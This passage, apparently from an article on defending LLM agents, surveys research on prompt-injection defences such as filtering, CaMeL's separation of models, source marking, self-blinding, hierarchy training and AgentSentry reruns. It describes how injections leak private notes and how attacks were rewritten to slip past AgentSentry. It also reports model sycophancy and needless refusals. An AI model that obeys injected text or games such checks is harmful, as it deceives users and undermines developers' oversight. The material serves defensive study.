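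Mallen suggests that text could pass a bad tendency from one agent to another without any visible sign of it, though he expects that serious misconduct by current models would still be noticeable. If he is right, monitoring what agents do would catch some cases that monitoring what they read would miss, but only after the tendency had reached another agent.

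## What reduces unwanted influence, and what it costs

Inspecting what agents have written, as METR did, reveals contamination after it has affected a decision. Developers can also act earlier by keeping a text out of the context, marking its source, telling the model to disregard it or training the model to weigh it properly. They can also rerun a decision without the text before the agent carries it out. Each of these measures has a drawback, such as lost information, needless refusals or extra computing.

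### Filtering passages

Suppose a filter removes 90% of bad passages and 10% of good ones. Its effect on 1,000 passages depends heavily on how many were bad to begin with:

| | 2% of passages bad | 40% of passages bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad passages removed | 18 of 20 | 360 of 400 |
| Good passages removed | 98 of 980 | 60 of 600 |
| Good passages lost for each bad one removed | 5.4 | 0.17 |
| Share of remaining passages that are bad | 0.2% | 6.9% |

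Let π be the share of bad passages, B the harm from leaving a bad one in, and G the harm from losing a good one. The filter is worth using if 0.9πB is greater than 0.1(1 − π)G, or

B / G > (1 − π) / 9π.

If 2% of passages are bad, the filter is worth using only if a bad passage does at least 5.4 times as much harm as losing a good one. That is plausible for an agent that makes payments, but less so for one that collects background reading. If 40% are bad, the filter is worth using even if a bad passage does only a fifth as much harm as losing a good one.

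The formula treats all good passages as equally useful. If a task depends on three particular good passages, the filter will remove at least one of them 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), however many bad passages there are. If an agent reads ten harmless passages, the chance that the filter removes at least one rises to 65%.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the defence AgentSentry, tested a small model trained to detect injections and found that it raised false alarms on 61% to 65% of harmless tasks. With GPT-4o as the agent, the detector cut the success rate of attacks from 26% to 10%, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 78% to 41%.

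### Separating reading from deciding

A developer can also keep untrusted text away from only the model that chooses the actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a design with two models, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how a system called CaMeL extends it:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. It never sees untrusted text.
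2. When the plan needs something from a document, a quarantined model with no access to tools reads the document and returns a value, such as an email address.
3. An interpreter stores the value under a name, with a tag that records where it came from. The privileged model can use the name in its plan but never sees the value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. For example, a policy might forbid sending private files to an address that came from a web page.

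A hidden command can't reach the model that writes the plan, so it can't add a tool call, but it can still change a value. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, gives an example for the basic two-model design. Under the plan, the quarantined model reads Alice's private notes and an outsider's email and writes a reply, which the system sends to the outsider. An injection in the email makes the model quote the notes in its reply, so the outsider receives them. CaMeL's tags are meant to catch such cases, but even a blocked call can leak information if the attacker can see what it contained. Showing the attacker only which tool the system refused is harmless.

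The $4.8 billion market figure would pass through this design unchanged, because the quarantined model would extract it correctly. But it would keep its source tag, whereas a saved note can lose its source. A developer could therefore write a policy requiring a second source before the agent uses a number from a trade website.

The main drawback is that some tasks become impossible. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the design fails when the untrusted text itself specifies the steps, for example when the user asks the agent to do whatever Alice requested in her email. ARGUS, which traces an action back to the passages behind it, was an attempt to handle such tasks. *Twin Agent* (2026) relaxes the separation. One agent reads everything and sends short hints to a second agent, which acts. The second agent then behaves much as an undefended agent would, but a hint could pass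 it a false claim.

### Marking where text came from

If the deciding model has to read the text, the developer can mark it as coming from outside. Zhang and colleagues tested explicit markers around tool output, which gave little protection on their own. The average success rate across three kinds of attack rose from 26% to 27% with GPT-4o and fell from 33% to 28% with Qwen3-Max.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) examined why marks have so little effect. A system message differs from a tool message in its position, its role and usually a label that names its source. The researchers varied each of these separately and tested 14 open-weight models on 1,080 scenarios with conflicting instructions, such as different ways to capitalise a field name.

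Among replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of cases when both were in the same message, but in only 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. The system role sometimes had the opposite of its intended effect. On tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, every model followed an operator's policy over a conflicting instruction less often when the policy was at the start of the system message than when the same labelled text was at the start of a user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points.

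The instructions in these scenarios were mostly harmless, so the results don't show how the models would treat a suspicious command. By the researchers' count, models mentioned a conflict or hedged in at most 2.9% of replies, so a user might never learn of one.

Explicit priority numbers aren't reliable either. Laddha and colleagues found no model that respected even two levels of priority in at least 95% of its usable replies. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, frontier models scored about 40% with up to 12 levels.

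### Asking a model to ignore information

Developers can also warn the model about untrusted text. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on tool output that contained unauthorised instructions. On average, models resisted the instructions 63% of the time with no warning, 69% with a brief one and 76% with a detailed one. The effect varied widely between models. The detailed warning raised Grok 4.20's score from 31% to 89%, but Qwen3-235B stayed at about 5%.

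These warnings are about commands, which a model can recognise and decline to follow. Ignoring a fact is harder, because the model has to work out what it would have answered if it had never read the fact. People are bad at this too. Once they know how something turned out, they struggle to recall how uncertain it seemed beforehand.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested whether models can decide as they would without knowing a person's race or gender. The study used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision had eight versions that varied the person's race and gender, and a ninth that left out both to get the model's blind answer.

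They expressed each answer as the log of the odds of "yes" against "no" and measured its average distance from the blind answer, ignoring the sign. A perfect score is 0:

| What the researchers told the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
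| Consider only a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 3.85 multiplies or divides the odds by about 47, though this may not change the answer if the model already gave it a very high probability. Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind answers. Some of this may be a side effect of the instructions, since telling the models to ignore race and gender made both more likely to answer yes overall.

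In the last row, the full description stayed in the context next to the rewritten one. The answers no longer differed significantly by race or gender, but they were much further from the blind answers than they were with no instruction, which comparing groups alone would not have shown.

### Denying the model access

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model, which sees only that prompt. They call this self-blinding. When the copy received a properly redacted description and the original model saw the copy's answer, the final answers were closer to the blind ones than with no intervention, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

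The models were worse at using the tool themselves, calling it in at most 35% of cases even when told to ignore race and gender or to answer as if they didn't know them. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these calls, but it left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of them. Christian and Mazor therefore supplied correctly redacted calls for the main test, so its results show how models use a blind answer but don't measure how well they can obtain one.

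They ran a similar test for sycophancy with 60 disputes, such as two roommates arguing over dishes. Each prompt gave both sides in full and labelled one of them as the user's. Switching the label moved the log odds towards the user's side by an average of 16.1 in Qwen and 9.3 in GPT-4.1. When the researchers told the models not to be sycophantic, Qwen still strongly favoured the user, but GPT-4.1 now favoured the other side by 5.9.

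The blind copies in this test saw only "Person D" and "Person Q". Access to their answers reduced sycophancy far more than instructions did, but didn't eliminate it. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's answer 83% of the time when that answer favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. For Qwen, the figures were 94% and 89%.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. However, the model that made the final decision could still see which side was the user's, so the bias in its ordinary answers may also have led it to overrule the copy. Returning the copy's answer directly would remove this problem.

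Self-blinding requires at least one extra model call, and somebody has to know what to remove. It would suit the van estimate, where an order number clearly shouldn't matter. It wouldn't help with the garden-robot budget, because market size is relevant and nobody has noticed that the figure is wrong. Sliding windows and removing earlier answers also withhold information from the model, and can withhold something it needs.

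### Asking for several estimates

Another approach is to leave the unwanted information in the context, ask the model for several estimates, and have a program average them. Like majority voting, averaging can't remove an error that all the estimates share.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked six configurations of models either for one answer or for five estimates with weights. In the anchoring test, the prompt gave a number from an unrelated random-number generator, which was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. Jhang used a logarithmic version of the anchoring index:

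index = ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor).

Using five estimates reduced anchoring in Qwen3-8B, which had anchored strongly, but increased it in gpt-oss-120b, which had hardly anchored at all. Qwen's average index fell from 0.95 to 0.34, and its estimate after the high anchor went from about 2.2 times its estimate after the low anchor to about 1.3 times. For gpt-oss-120b, the average index rose from 0.04 to 0.20, and the ratio between the two estimates rose from 1.03 to 1.17.

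Neither comparison was among the 45 tests Jhang preregistered, which covered several kinds of bias. Eleven of those tests showed a reliable effect in the predicted or tested direction, but only one effect was reliably larger than the minimum set in advance, and it was harmful. In that test, the prompt told gpt-oss-120b that something had happened and then asked how likely it was. Asking for five estimates moved the model's answers about 11 percentage points further from 100%. In Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same change reduced the error by about 4 points.

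A follow-up experiment suggests that asking for weights itself causes some of the error. The request raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points, while using the weights instead of a plain average changed them by less than 0.1 points.

Jhang also told models the outcome of a situation and asked them to ignore it when judging the situation. Four configurations, including Sonnet 5.5, then gave the outcome a lower probability on average than they had without knowing it. This resembles GPT-4.1's shift against the user, and in both cases the models may have overcorrected when told to disregard information. Jhang doesn't identify the cause.

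### Training models to follow the hierarchy

Developers can also train models to give each source the right weight. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should treat instructions in tool output as information. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, has much the same rule for documents, search results and tool output. Under that rule, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account when deciding how to help, rather than simply obey them.

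Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to follow a hierarchy of system, developer, user and tool messages. Starting from the top, let B be the set of replies still allowed and C the set that satisfies the next message. Then

new B = B ∩ C if at least one reply is in both sets, and B otherwise.

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with every higher-ranked one. Taken literally, this rule is more permissive than the Model Spec. For example, a web page's instruction to end the answer with a disclaimer is compatible with almost any request, so the rule would allow the agent to follow it.

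Models often follow injected instructions. McCauley and colleagues found that models resisted injected instructions to disclose information 80% of the time, but resisted those about the format of an answer only 50% of the time and those to misreport what a tool had returned only 45% of the time.

For each training task, Guo and colleagues put a rule in a high-ranking message, such as a ban on a certain word, and wrote a short program to check whether the reply obeyed it. Another model then wrote a lower-ranking message designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tried it out and revised it. GPT-5-Mini earned a reward when its reply passed the check. The training had these effects:

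| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal test of prompt injections | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The human attackers were 127 paid workers who could revise their attacks. Their results are a better guide to how the model would perform against a determined attacker than the perfect score on the internal test, which used a fixed set of attacks. Adding a second check on the model's output lowered the workers' success rate further, to 7.1%.

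Training can also make a model refuse too much. Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that look forbidden in the training data, and withheld the model's reward if it refused them. Without these requests, average robustness was slightly higher (95.7%), but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

The benefits of remedies also don't simply add together when they are combined. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the untrusted text made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly reduced its capability. Safeguards of this kind reduced the trained model's capability more and helped it less, and some made it less robust.

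### Rerunning a decision without the suspect text

AgentSentry leaves the model as it is and tests each decision before the agent carries it out:

1. After the agent reads tool output and proposes an action, AgentSentry saves the agent's state.
2. It replaces the user's request with a fixed question, which asks whether anything in the tool output is trying to direct the agent. If so, the model quotes that text and gives the action it would lead to.
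3. A program deletes the quoted text and keeps everything else.
4. AgentSentry reruns both the user's request and the fixed question with the cleaned output, without carrying out any action.
5. If the proposed action disappears in the first rerun, and the action named in step 2 disappears in the second, AgentSentry concludes that the injected text caused the proposal. The agent continues from the cleaned output.

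AgentSentry also compares results across three successive readings to catch influence that builds up slowly. It scores a proposed action mainly by the measure of influence defined at the start, calculated from runs with the original and the cleaned output. Each condition ran only once in the tests, so a chance difference could have looked like influence. Step 5 reduces this risk by requiring a second sign.

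Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on AgentDojo, a public set of tasks in banking, travel, office work and workplace chat. The table gives percentages without AgentSentry and then with it:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack | False alarms with AgentSentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 38.9 → 0 | 40.2 → 71.7 | 72.2 → 75.3 | 5.2 |
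| GPT-4o | 26.2 → 0 | 50.4 → 74.1 | 78.4 → 76.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 33.2 → 0 | 57.7 → 82.5 | 85.6 → 80.4 | 4.1 |

None of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded, though the true success rate for similar attacks could be as high as about 0.4%. On office tasks under attack, Qwen3-Max completed 92% of its work when AgentSentry let it continue from the cleaned output, but only 55% when AgentSentry stopped the task at each alarm.

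Longer tasks were harder to protect. In 96 workflows in which the agent read between 3 and 24 items, 11 attacks succeeded. The researchers also rewrote attacks to get around AgentSentry's methods. Of the 19 rewritten attacks that worked on an undefended agent, two still succeeded against AgentSentry. Both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. The fixed question checks for text meant to direct the agent, so it can miss a wrong address, just as *ConsistencyGate* accepts a false claim if the source really made it.

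The reruns also made Qwen3-Max slower on tasks without an attack: it took 38 seconds instead of 17, made 8.0 calls to the model instead of 4.5, and used 2.5 times as many tokens. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains an attack (an invented figure). If a third of attacks would otherwise succeed, AgentSentry prevents one successful attack about every 3,000 runs, adding about 17 hours of running time. If only 0.2% would otherwise succeed, preventing one takes 500,000 runs and adds about 2,900 hours. That could still be worthwhile for an agent that moves large sums of money, but probably not for one that summarises the news.
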